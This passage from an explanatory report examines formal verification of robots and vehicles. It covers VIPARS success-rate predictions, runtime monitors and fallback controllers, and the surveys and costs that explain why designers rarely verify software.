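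VIPARS also makes other approximations. When a wall cuts off a bell curve, VIPARS replaces each piece with a complete bell curve that has the same mean and variance. It also moves time forward in fixed steps. None of these approximations has a limit on how much it can change the answer. Even with a perfect model of the robot and the building, VIPARS would only estimate the success rate, whereas the braking proof and the search of the five-state corridor gave exact results about their models.

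### Forty runs down a hallway

An estimate can still be accurate enough to be useful, and the team tested theirs by experiment. They first measured how far the Pioneer strayed when it drove straight lines of different lengths and turned through different angles. They used these measurements to set the errors in the robot model.

In one of the small early tests, the robot drove past a box that represented a corner, with no sensors to help it avoid a collision. VIPARS predicted that the robot would succeed less than 80 per cent of the time. The test statistic reported by Lyons and colleagues implies that the predicted success rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the observed rate in 40 trials.

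The team published two larger experiments in 2015. In the first, the robot followed five waypoints through an area of about 60 by 20 metres. It drove up a ramp to a loading dock, entered the building, went down a 40-metre hallway, turned a corner and entered the room at the end. It relied on dead reckoning and did not try to avoid obstacles.

VIPARS calculated a success probability for each waypoint separately. For the whole mission, the team multiplied them:

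0.91 × 0.99 × 0.81 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.715

The predicted success rate was therefore 71.5 per cent. The real robot reached the room in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 per cent. In most of the 12 failures, it got stuck at the corner near the third waypoint, which had the lowest predicted probability.

In the second experiment, the robot had 60 seconds to find a red bucket in a single, mostly empty room of about 10 by 12 metres. It wandered until its camera, which had a field of view of about 40 degrees, saw something red. A laser scanner kept it away from the walls. This time the model included the walls, the camera and the laser. VIPARS predicted that the robot would succeed 85 per cent of the time. The team moved the bucket around the room over 106 runs, and the robot found it in time in 88 of them, or 83 per cent.

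| Mission | Predicted success | Observed success | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 71.5% | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% |
| Room search | 85% | 88 of 106 (83%) | 75% to 89% |

### How much the agreement proves

The team tested whether the real success rates were significantly lower than the predicted ones and found that they were not. For the room search, they judged it safe to conclude that the prediction was valid. That conclusion is too strong, because a test with too few runs can miss a real difference. If the true success rate in the hallway had been 60 per cent instead of 72, a test with 40 runs would have missed the difference about 44 per cent of the time. A guess of 80 per cent for both missions would have passed the same tests.

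The close match in the hallway, with gaps of about 2 percentage points, was also partly luck. Even if 71.5 per cent were exactly right, the result of 40 runs would typically differ from it by about 7 points. Measuring the true rate to within 5 points would take about 310 runs.

The uncertainty could affect the decision to send the robot. A commander who required an 80 per cent chance of finding the bucket would have sent it, because VIPARS predicted 85 per cent, but after 106 runs it is still unclear whether the true rate is above 80 per cent.

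VIPARS correctly identified the hardest part of the route, which is better evidence for the method than the overall percentage. A designer could have used that information to change how the robot approaches the third waypoint. But the model of the hallway contained no walls, so it could not have predicted that the robot would get stuck on a corner. VIPARS probably identified the third leg as the hardest because it was the longest, at about 42 metres, and so allowed the most dead-reckoning error to build up. A large error made the robot miss its waypoint in the model and hit the corner in the building.

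The two failure rates happened to be similar, but nothing in the calculation ensures that they match. If a builder moved the corner 20 centimetres into the robot's path, the real robot would fail more often and the prediction would stay the same. The room search is a better test in this respect because its model included the walls. However, the model treated the room as an empty rectangle, while the real one had cabinets and crates along the sides.

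Multiplying the five probabilities also assumes that success at one waypoint is unrelated to success at the next. This is doubtful with dead reckoning, because a robot that leaves one waypoint 20 centimetres off course starts the next leg with the same error. The overall probability of success could be higher or lower as a result, since errors that carry over make later legs harder, but fewer runs fail overall if the same runs tend to fail at several waypoints.

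The experiments also required more expert work than the finished tool is supposed to. The researchers translated both missions into PARS by hand, following the procedure that a program would later carry out. They had built only the part of the promised library of environment models that their own tests needed. A designer with a different robot, or a building with carpets and stairs, would need somebody to measure the errors and write a new model.

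### Automatic translation and a second robot

In *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues (2014) automated the translation step with software that converts MissionLab programs into PARS. They report accurate predictions for another biohazard search. Designers can now draw a mission and have it checked without learning process algebra. Somebody still had to write a PARS version of each MissionLab behaviour, so a mistake in one would affect every mission that uses that behaviour.

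Lyons, Arkin and colleagues also applied the method to missions with two robots. *Verifying and Validating Multirobot Missions* (2014) applied it to bounding overwatch, an infantry tactic in which one soldier advances while another keeps watch. When the first robot reaches its position, it sends the message "Cleared", and the second robot moves up. *Probabilistic Verification of Multi-robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (2015) added uncertainty about the building's layout.

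*Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, describes 100 trials of such a mission, with one to three rubbish bins in the way. The designer knew roughly where the bins might be, but not whether they would be there, so the model had to cover both the case where the robot meets a bin and the case where the way is clear.

These possibilities caused a problem for the mixture of bell curves. Suppose one curve represents robots close to a bin and another represents robots well away from it. Only the robots close to the bin should swerve, but the original calculation could make both groups swerve because it did not record which positions had produced which sensor readings. The team solved this by giving each curve a colour and giving the same colour to the sensor readings that came from it. VIPARS then combines only positions and readings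 of the same colour when it calculates the next movement.

A mission succeeded if both robots finished within a chosen distance of their goals and before a chosen deadline. For the distance requirement, VIPARS predicted certain failure when the limit was half a metre and certain success when it was 2 metres. Its predictions were least accurate between these limits. Near the edge of the region where VIPARS predicted certain success, the real robots succeeded about 99 per cent of the time.

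Lyons and colleagues consider an error of 1 percentage point small enough to keep high confidence in that region. It would be small enough for many missions, but one failure disproves a claim of certainty. By the earlier rule for test runs, one failure in 100 is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7 per cent, which would be too high for a mission in which failure could release a virus.

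The two-robot model also left out some causes of team failure, including late or lost messages and one robot pushing the other. VIPARS kept at most ten bell curves for each variable, and the researchers suggest this limit may explain some of the errors. When two robots could finish their tasks in different orders, the method followed only the most likely order, because checking all of them would take too long. The calculation could therefore miss a collision that resulted from a rare order.

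### Checking code that somebody else wrote

All these missions used behaviours that the team had rewritten in PARS, but many robots also depend on large libraries of existing code that developers don't want to rewrite. In their 2017 study, Lyons and colleagues included an existing program, adaptive Monte Carlo localization, in the calculation. It compares laser scans with a map to estimate the robot's position, which corrects the errors of dead reckoning.

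Ordinary code takes one position and returns one estimate, but VIPARS works with a distribution of positions. The researchers therefore designed a wrapper that samples positions from the distribution, runs the real code on each, and builds a new distribution from the results. This lets VIPARS check the same code that the robot will run. A rewritten version might contain new mistakes or lack the ones in the original.

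The experiments used a simplified wrapper that ran the code only on the mean position and added a fixed amount of spread to the result. The localization program retains information from earlier scans, so testing many samples would have required resetting it and replaying the robot's whole journey for each one. The predicted mean therefore came from the real code, but the predicted uncertainty was largely an assumption.

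The researchers tested two missions, with 50 real runs of each. One group made the predictions, the other ran the robot, and the two groups compared results only at the end. This prevented them from adjusting the model to fit the experiment.

VIPARS predicted the robot's final position well, but was much worse at predicting how long the journey took. For one mission with a time limit of 415 seconds, it predicted an 18 per cent chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs (76 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 63 to 86 per cent, so chance cannot explain the difference.

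The cause is that VIPARS represents the robot's position as a distribution but measures time only by counting steps of the calculation. A small error in the predicted time can then produce a large error in the probability. For example, if finishing times varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, shifting them all by 16 seconds, or about 4 per cent of the time limit, would turn a 76 per cent chance of success into an 18 per cent chance. Lyons and colleagues propose to represent time as a distribution too.

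They also advise designers to avoid requirements for which VIPARS predicts neither certain success nor certain failure. Designers can often do this by allowing more time or using a better robot. But a commander facing a deadline may be unable to change the time limit, and needs an accurate probability most when the outcome is in doubt.

The calculation may be more useful for comparing designs. Lyons and colleagues used it to check whether a robot needs localization. For one of the two missions, VIPARS predicted that a robot with dead reckoning alone would collide with something every time. When they moved the last waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted success. They did not test either prediction on the real robot. If the predictions are right, a designer could leave out a large piece of software by slightly changing the route.

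They also tried replacing the localization code with a simple formula, in which the robot's estimate starts at the dead-reckoning position and moves towards the true one. The weight on dead reckoning shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, so after 300 steps it is about 5 per cent. The formula runs faster than the real code and needs no wrapper. It predicted journey times about as well as the wrapped code did, but the wrapped code matched the real robot more closely overall.

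All the missions that Arkin and colleagues list in an overview of their validation work used a Pioneer 3-AT on a flat indoor floor. The experiments therefore support using VIPARS for slow, wheeled robots with well-measured errors, but provide little evidence about drones, rough ground or places with people. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the translation depends heavily on how MissionLab programs are built and would be harder for other software.

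### Choosing a tool

Two other tools suit different problems. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, takes a finite model with probabilities on the transitions between its states and calculates how likely the model is to satisfy a formula. KeYmaera X is the successor to KeYmaera, the theorem prover used for the braking and aircraft proofs in earlier sections.

| | VIPARS | PRISM | KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
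| Typical question | How likely is this robot to reach the room in time? | How likely is this finite model to meet its specification? | Does the system stay safe in every run? |
| Position | Continuous, as bell curves | Divided into a finite number of states | Continuous, as equations of motion |
| Work for the user | Draw the mission and choose or build an environment model | Write the model and specification | Write the model and often guide the proof |
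| Result | An estimate with no limit on its error | A probability with only small numerical errors | A proof that a small trusted program checks |
| Main weakness | May discard rare outcomes | Too many states in large models | Needs firm limits on speeds, delays and forces |

The hospital's delivery robot could use all three tools. PRISM is a good choice for checking whether the robot crosses the corridor before its deadline, because that depends on a few states and the chance that people leave. KeYmaera X can check whether the robot can always stop before a wall, covering all values of speed, distance and braking force at once. VIPARS would be more suitable for estimating where the robot ends up after a long drive with slipping wheels, provided somebody had programmed the robot in MissionLab.

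Lyons and colleagues object that PRISM's users have to rewrite their algorithm for the tool, which takes expertise and may introduce differences from the real code. The objection is fair for a large program such as the localization library. It matters less for the corridor, whose five-state model anyone can compare with the program.

A designer should also consider ordinary simulation, in which a computer draws random errors and simulates the mission 10,000 times instead of passing bell curves through the flow function. For a success rate near 72 per cent, the sampling error would be less than 1 percentage point. Simulation doesn't require the robot's position to follow bell curves, and it can record the time of every run, which would avoid the 2017 study's trouble with time limits. If the designer only wants to know whether a mission is likely to succeed, simulating the same model may be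 as good as VIPARS or better. Like physical testing, it is much less useful when failures must be extremely rare.

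## Watching the assumptions while the system runs

All the calculations in the previous section describe a model, and a robot's surroundings may stop matching that model during a mission. A runtime monitor can detect some of these changes, but it prevents harm only if the system also has a safe fallback action and enough time to carry it out. Azaiez and colleagues found runtime verification, which uses such monitors to check a system's behaviour while it operates, in 24 of the 181 papers on robots they reviewed, and its use has risen substantially since 2013.

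### Checking each change against the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method of the same name that checks whether the real system still behaves like the verified model. The paper uses a water tank to show why monitoring the safety requirement itself is too late. If the requirement is that the tank never overflows, a monitor that waits for a violation raises its alarm after the tank has overflowed.

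The tank's controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. In the model, the level changes by f × t in t seconds. If the rim is at height m, the controller may fill no faster than (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement.

Suppose the tank is 1 metre deep, the level is 0.6 metres and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The level may then rise by at most (1 − 0.6)/2, or 0.2 metres per second. ModelPlex derives these checks from the model:

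| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks here |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the valves move | The commanded flow is at most 0.2 |
| Model monitor | At the next measurement | The level has changed by flow × time, and no more than 2 seconds have passed |
| Prediction monitor | Before the valves move | The tank would not overflow even if the water rose somewhat faster than commanded |

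Suppose a faulty valve adds 0.05 metres per second to the flow. A command of 0.2 passes the controller monitor, but after two seconds enough water has flowed in to reach 1.1 metres, so the tank has overflowed. The model monitor detects the extra water only then. If the engineers have set the prediction monitor to allow for an extra 0.05, it rejects any command above 0.15 and prevents the overflow.

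ModelPlex derives a check from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. A computer can't test that statement quickly, because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations. So the theorem prover rewrites it as simple arithmetic on the measured values, and proves that whenever the arithmetic holds, the original statement does too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime by plugging in measurements.

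Engineers can easily make mistakes when they write the checks by hand. For example, the tank model resets its timer to zero in every cycle, so an engineer might require the timer to read zero. But by the next measurement the timer has been running for up to two seconds.

KeYmaera X automatically derived the controller monitors for four case studies in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. The largest monitor, for a car that obeys speed limits, contains 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which an onboard computer can evaluate almost instantly.

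While the checks succeed, the proof about the model applies to the real system. If one fails, Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if reality stays within a known distance of the model. Otherwise anything might happen between two measurements, and the fallback is only a best effort. They must also assume that engineers have verified the fallback and that sensor errors stay within known limits.

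Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tried such monitors on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. They extended the proof to the machine code that runs the checks. The robot measured, decided and acted about five times a second. When a faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from it, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. Bohrer and colleagues say false alarms were not excessive but give no rate.

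The simulations included obstacles designed to break the model's assumptions. The monitor detected these violations, but it is unclear whether the robot avoided collisions. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a plot labels the same runs as collisions caused by the environment. Collisions would be consistent with the theory, which guarantees only a best effort outside the assumed range.

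### Braking on a wet road

The longer the fallback takes, the earlier a monitor must act. Suppose a car's designers have proved that it stops in time if its brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared. The car is approaching stopped traffic at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, and rain has reduced the braking to 4. Its stopping distance, v²/(2b), has grown from about 19 metres to 28.

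If the car starts to brake 18.75 metres from the queue, as the proof permits, the model monitor soon detects a discrepancy. After a tenth of a second, the car should have slowed to 14.4 metres per second but is still travelling at 14.6. By then the brakes are fully on, so the monitor can't make the car brake any harder. The car hits the queue at 8.7 metres per second, or about 19 miles per hour.

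*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure everything exactly, makes the same point in general terms. A monitor that watches physical effects detects a violation as early as the measurements allow, but that can be too late for a fallback, which is guaranteed to recover only if it acts when the violation begins.

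The table shows what happens on the wet road if the car plans for different braking strengths. It allows 0.3 seconds between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, during which the car travels 4.5 metres.

| Braking the car plans for | Monitor acts at | Brakes start at | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 23.3 m | 18.8 m | Hits the queue at 8.7 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 27.0 m | 22.5 m | Hits the queue at 6.7 m/s |
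| 4 m/s² | 32.6 m | 28.1 m | Stops just in time |

The monitor must therefore act at least 32.6 metres from the queue, about 0.6 seconds earlier than the dry-road figure suggests. Gentle braking earlier in the journey would not have revealed the problem, because a road that allows a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared also allows 2. The car needs other evidence, such as a rain sensor reading or the record of a recent hard stop, so that it can slow down in advance. At 12.2 metres per second, it can stop within the original 18.75 metres even on the wet road.

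A prediction monitor that always uses a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared needs no evidence of rain, but the car must start braking 9.4 metres earlier than necessary on every dry road. The middle row shows the danger of choosing a bound that is only slightly too optimistic. Platzer told MIRI about a similar case in a model of the European Train Control System. Someone had used a few simulations to choose the point at which trains start to brake, and the trains in the model collided when the speed rose a little.

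### A simple controller in reserve

The tank's fallback was a single action, but a fallback can also be a complete second controller. In the Simplex architecture, engineers can use a complex controller they cannot verify because a simple one they can verify serves as its fallback.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with a simple method such as bubble sort may take 500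 billion. The output is always correct, and a fault in the fast program can only delay it.

Checking a command to a vehicle is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular movement of the controls is "correct". Simplex asks only whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state to which the command would lead.
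3. If the simple controller could keep the system stable from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

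The guarantee covers the critical property, such as stable flight, and a minimum level of performance. For it to hold, engineers must show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for. Sha gives no measurements from the 777, so the example illustrates the design but does not show how often the secondary controller has been needed.

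Simplex also depends on the calculation in step 2. If a car's monitor assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, it will accept commands on the wet road that leave the simple controller unable to stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer criticise earlier designs of this kind for assuming that the physical system matches its model perfectly. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex can guard an unverified controller as Simplex does, but also checks the physical model. An engineer could combine the two by using ModelPlex to decide when the simple controller takes over.

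Even a simple controller can be difficult to verify. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the controller with checks at runtime. Before each new command, the system must confirm that it still has a way to reach safety.

### Proving again and again that an escape remains

Road traffic suits this approach because no designer can list every situation in advance. The car can instead carry out a small proof about the situation it is in, and repeat it several times a second. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, later developed a faster one, which works as follows:

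1. Any planner, including one trained by machine learning, proposes a path based on what other road users will probably do.
2. The verifier calculates everywhere that the other road users could legally go over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of those places.
4. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
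5. If it succeeds, the car follows the new path. If not, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including its emergency manoeuvre.

As in the robot's braking proof, the car stays safe from one decision to the next. Every plan it accepts contains an escape, so if a new plan fails the check, the car still has the escape from the last plan it accepted.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. When the car accelerated towards a dummy vehicle, the emergency manoeuvre stopped it just in front. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In recorded traffic, predicting other road users' movements and planning the manoeuvre took about 36 milliseconds on average. A car at 15 metres per second travels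 about half a metre in that time.

The BMW stayed safe in all 127 runs, but by the 3/n rule this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.4 per cent, and the staged scenarios were simpler than ordinary traffic. The experiments show that the method runs fast enough and that a real car can follow its emergency manoeuvres. The claim that the car never causes a collision depends on the proof, which relies on several assumptions.

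The verifier assumes that other road users obey the law and that the car detects them as soon as they come into view. In the experiments, it also assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 metres per second, which a running child can exceed. It planned for braking of at most 4 metres per second squared. With that limit, the car in the wet-road example would have stopped in time, but on ice it might not. A missed detection or weak brakes could cause a collision, so Pek and Althoff go too far when they say they can show, after any collision, that another road user broke the rules.

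### False alarms

A fallback that starts too often makes a system useless, and sudden braking can be dangerous in traffic. Pek and Althoff measured how often the car would intervene by running their verifier on recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier made 6,157 checks and failed to find a safe plan in 101 of them, or 1.64 per cent. They examined each failure by hand.

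| Reason for the failed check | Number | Real danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car was too uncertain about its surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The model left out right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program missed an escape that existed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | No |

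More than half of the failures were therefore false alarms. The drives took 23 minutes on average, so 1.64 per cent amounts to about four failed checks a minute. There would be fewer separate interventions, because one event can cause several failures in a row, as the vehicle in the parking area did. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff argue that passengers would hardly notice, but the person drove throughout, so nobody tested how passengers or the drivers behind would react.

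Adding right-of-way rules to the model would remove the largest group of false alarms. It would also add the assumption that other drivers give way when they should, so the guarantee would no longer cover drivers who don't.

Engineers must decide how much deviation a monitor should tolerate. Wider limits reduce false alarms but hide larger faults. Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required the tank's level to match the model perfectly would raise an alarm at almost every measurement. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor therefore accepts any reading that some permitted combination of sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance could explain.

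Waiting for a second failed check before acting also reduces false alarms. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot makes five checks a second, and one in 100,000 gives a false alarm. The robot would stop unnecessarily about 1.4 times in every eight-hour shift. If the errors are independent, requiring two failures in a row would almost eliminate these stops, but the robot would react to real problems a fifth of a second later. That delay is harmless for a slow robot, but a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time.

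### Hazards that no sensor detects

A monitor compares measurements with a model, so it cannot detect something that has no effect on the measurements. Suppose a robot drives towards a glass door with a wall 5 metres behind it, and its laser passes through the glass. The measured distance to the wall shrinks exactly as the model predicts, and every check succeeds until the robot hits the door. Platzer told MIRI that without sensing it is "virtually impossible to control anything safely", and a monitor depends on sensors as much as the controller does.

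The monitor can detect some sensor failures. The laser on Bohrer and colleagues' robot detected obstacles about 94 per cent of the time. If an obstacle 20 centimetres ahead vanishes from one reading to the next, the measured distance jumps, and the monitor can raise an alarm if the model doesn't allow such a jump. An obstacle that the laser has never detected causes no jump. A second kind of sensor helps if it fails in different circumstances. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, would detect the glass door.

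### When stopping is not safe

As Lyons and colleagues point out, monitoring works only if a supervisor can step in or the system can be disabled without consequence. The first condition is hard to meet in the wet-road example. The warning has to come about 0.6 seconds earlier than the dry-road plan requires, and a remote operator who needs two seconds to understand the situation would need it another 30 metres earlier. A car therefore needs an automatic fallback, although a person can fill that role for a slow delivery robot.

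The second condition fails more often than designers may expect. MIRI's interview with Platzer quotes a 1999 warning by the researcher Levitt that robots on roads and in homes will routinely meet unexpected events, and that halting at each one would be impractical and even unsafe. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and may land on a delivery robot driving below. The danger is greater in a city, where concrete buildings block the signal more often than in a suburb.

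One remedy is to make the drone land only in prepared zones on roofs, and another is to restrict where it may fly. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose that regulators approve a system for particular uses in particular places and revise the list as they gather evidence, much as drug regulators first approve a medicine for limited use. The drone might start in suburbs and move into the city once engineers have measured how often it loses its connection there.

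Some systems can never stop safely but can still have a fallback. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so the 777's secondary controller keeps it flying. A fallback needs a condition that the system can maintain until somebody solves the problem. A car can usually wait on the shoulder, and a patient's health monitor may be able to keep giving the last safe dose until a nurse arrives.

A robot halfway through disarming a bomb may have no safe state to fall back to, so its designers need an advance guarantee for that stage. Before the robot touches the bomb, a monitor can still check the arm's grip, the signal strength and the camera image quality, and call off the attempt if any is inadequate, while the robot can still drive away.

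## Why designers seldom do the verification themselves

The designers of a bomb-disposal robot need a performance guarantee before the robot touches a bomb, so they must verify its program or find somebody who can. Few designers of autonomous systems do either. Since at least 1990, practitioners have disputed the common view that the mathematics is to blame.

### How much mathematics the work takes

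Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems, and they include formal verification. In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, Hall (1990) denied that they require highly trained mathematicians. Hall's employer, the software company Praxis, wrote specifications in Z, a notation that requires only set theory and logic. Hall wrote that people with no mathematical background can learn this mathematics in less than a week, and Z in another week or two. A team may also need about ten days of help from an experienced person on a real project.

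Writing a specification in Z could settle questions that English left open. Praxis used Z to specify a set of tools that kept track of tasks and the documents each task produced. The specification required every task to have at least one document, so deleting a task's last document must also delete the task. Hall thinks an English description would probably have left that decision to the programmer.

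But the team proved nothing about the finished program. Hall says proofs need "a much higher level of mathematical skill" and that it is unrealistic to expect most software engineers to do them easily. Hall's denial therefore applies only to specifications, whereas a performance guarantee also needs a proof or calculation.

Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, finds specifications harder to write than Hall suggests, and proofs harder still. Even researchers made mistakes when writing temporal logic, which supports this view.

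However, proofs can be hard without using advanced mathematics. Proving that a robot stops before a wall takes little more than school algebra, but proofs about real programs can be extremely long and detailed. Gerwin Klein's team verified seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls how programs use memory and hardware. In the slides for his talk *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein (2016) reports a colleague's observation that learning the team's theorem prover was easy and learning about kernels was not too bad, but the hard part was finding one's way around 500,000 lines of proof.

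### What users and developers say

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 people in US aerospace about what was holding formal methods back, especially in their own organisations. They gave 120 answers, and the largest category was education, with 27.

Few of the 27 answers were clearly about mathematics, even though the result seems to support the mathematical explanation. Seven called for general education about formal methods, six for more experts, six for training in how to apply the methods, and three for training in how to judge the results for certification. A manager who has never heard of model checking needs information about it rather than training in mathematics.

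The people who used the methods rarely mentioned education. They gave only 2 of the 27 answers that mentioned it, while experts gave 12, novices 10 and managers 3. But there were only five users, too few to support a firm conclusion. Five interviewees complained that the tools were hard to use, and three of them named no other obstacle.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 people online, asking them to rate obstacles to their own future use of formal methods as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Respondents rated scalability, meaning how well the methods work on large systems, as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Practitioners were more concerned about scalability, and non-practitioners about skills. About 70 per cent of practitioners who had used process calculi, a family of notations similar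 to PARS, rated scalability as tough.

Mathematics may look like the main obstacle to people who have not used formal methods, with size becoming the main obstacle once they start. But the practitioners would not include engineers who gave up because of the mathematics, and the 46 non-practitioners don't represent those engineers either, because many were students. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less in future rated poor tools as their top obstacle.

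In *Towards a Verifiable Toolchain for Robotics*, Street, Warsame and colleagues surveyed 60 people who build autonomous systems, as part of CONVINCE, an EU project that is developing verification tools for robots. Only 15 per cent included model checking in their testing, compared with 88 per cent who used simulation and 78 per cent who tested manually. Yet 78 per cent felt a need for more systematic testing or verification.

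Many of these developers already use some of the necessary mathematics. In the previous year, 64 per cent had used finite-state machines, which are much like the five-state model of the corridor. The developers would still have to learn to write specifications and model the robot's surroundings. When Street and colleagues asked whether they would put effort into writing formal models, the average answer was 2.67 on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 5 (definitely no). The researchers describe the developers as generally willing, but this average is only slightly better than the neutral score of 3.

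### What experts say about everyone else

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 specialists what limits wider adoption of formal methods in industry. Each could choose up to 12 factors from a list.

| Factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
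| The methods fit poorly into industrial design work | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers do not know about the methods | 57.7% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods cost too much and bring no obvious immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

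These are experts' opinions about other people. Many of the experts invented or teach the methods, so they may be inclined to blame a lack of training rather than the methods themselves. They also think highly of the methods, with 58.5 per cent judging them profitable in the medium and long term and only 2.3 per cent seeing no return.

The experts may still be right about training. Garavel and colleagues report that formal methods courses are shrinking at many universities, probably because people consider them too difficult. Half the experts thought universities pay too little attention to the subject.

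These surveys cannot show why a typical designer has never tried formal verification. Davis chose people known to have an interest in formal methods or experience with them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler recruited partly through specialist channels, and only 1 or 2 per cent of the people they may have reached responded. The experience of teams that completed large proofs is better evidence of the obstacles.

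### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of work per line of code. At the same rate, verifying 100,000 lines of robot software would take 230 person-years.

Larger programs could take even more work per line to verify. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs, which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof. The ratio of proof to code also varies between projects. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof, a ratio of a little over five to one.

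Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that formally verifying seL4 cost less than traditional certification to the highest standard, but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded software. Klein's 2016 slides put the cost at two to three times that of ordinary engineering, so these estimates are rough. A company that would otherwise pay for the strictest certification might save money with a proof, but most others would spend far more than they do now.

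Projects that reuse a verified component can share the work of verifying it. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, has made successful test flights with the verified kernel seL4. The kernel keeps critical software, such as flight planning, separate from less trustworthy programs on the same computer. In a security test, attackers with full control of one of the less trusted parts could not disrupt the rest of the system. But the proof about the kernel does not show that the helicopter will reach its destination or avoid a hill.

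Proofs are also hard to schedule. Donaldson explains that people working on a proof never know how close they are to finishing. A minor step may need an extra condition, which they then have to add to every theorem that depends on that step. A manager who runs out of money can release a program that has passed 95 per cent of its tests, but a nearly finished proof doesn't establish the theorem.

### Programs that keep changing

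A proof is valid only for the version of the program that the engineers verified. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this would make verification impractical. In a passage Donaldson quotes, they said that real programs need maintenance and modification, and saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

The seL4 team later added a feature called reply capabilities to the kernel, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, a twentieth of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about having to start again, but they were right that changes can require a lot of work. Few managers would accept an extra person-year for one new feature. Klein quotes a colleague's conclusion that "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." The team worked on the original proof from 2005 to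 2009 and was still maintaining it in 2016.

Yet respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey rated maintaining proofs and other verification results the least difficult of the listed obstacles. The mix of methods they had used may explain this. Among practitioners, model-checking users seldom rated maintenance as tough, while theorem-proving users were among the most likely to do so. After a small change, an engineer can often update the model and rerun the model checker, but someone has to repair a broken proof. If so, frequent software updates are a weaker reason to avoid model checking than to avoid theorem proving.

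### Tools that stop working after small edits

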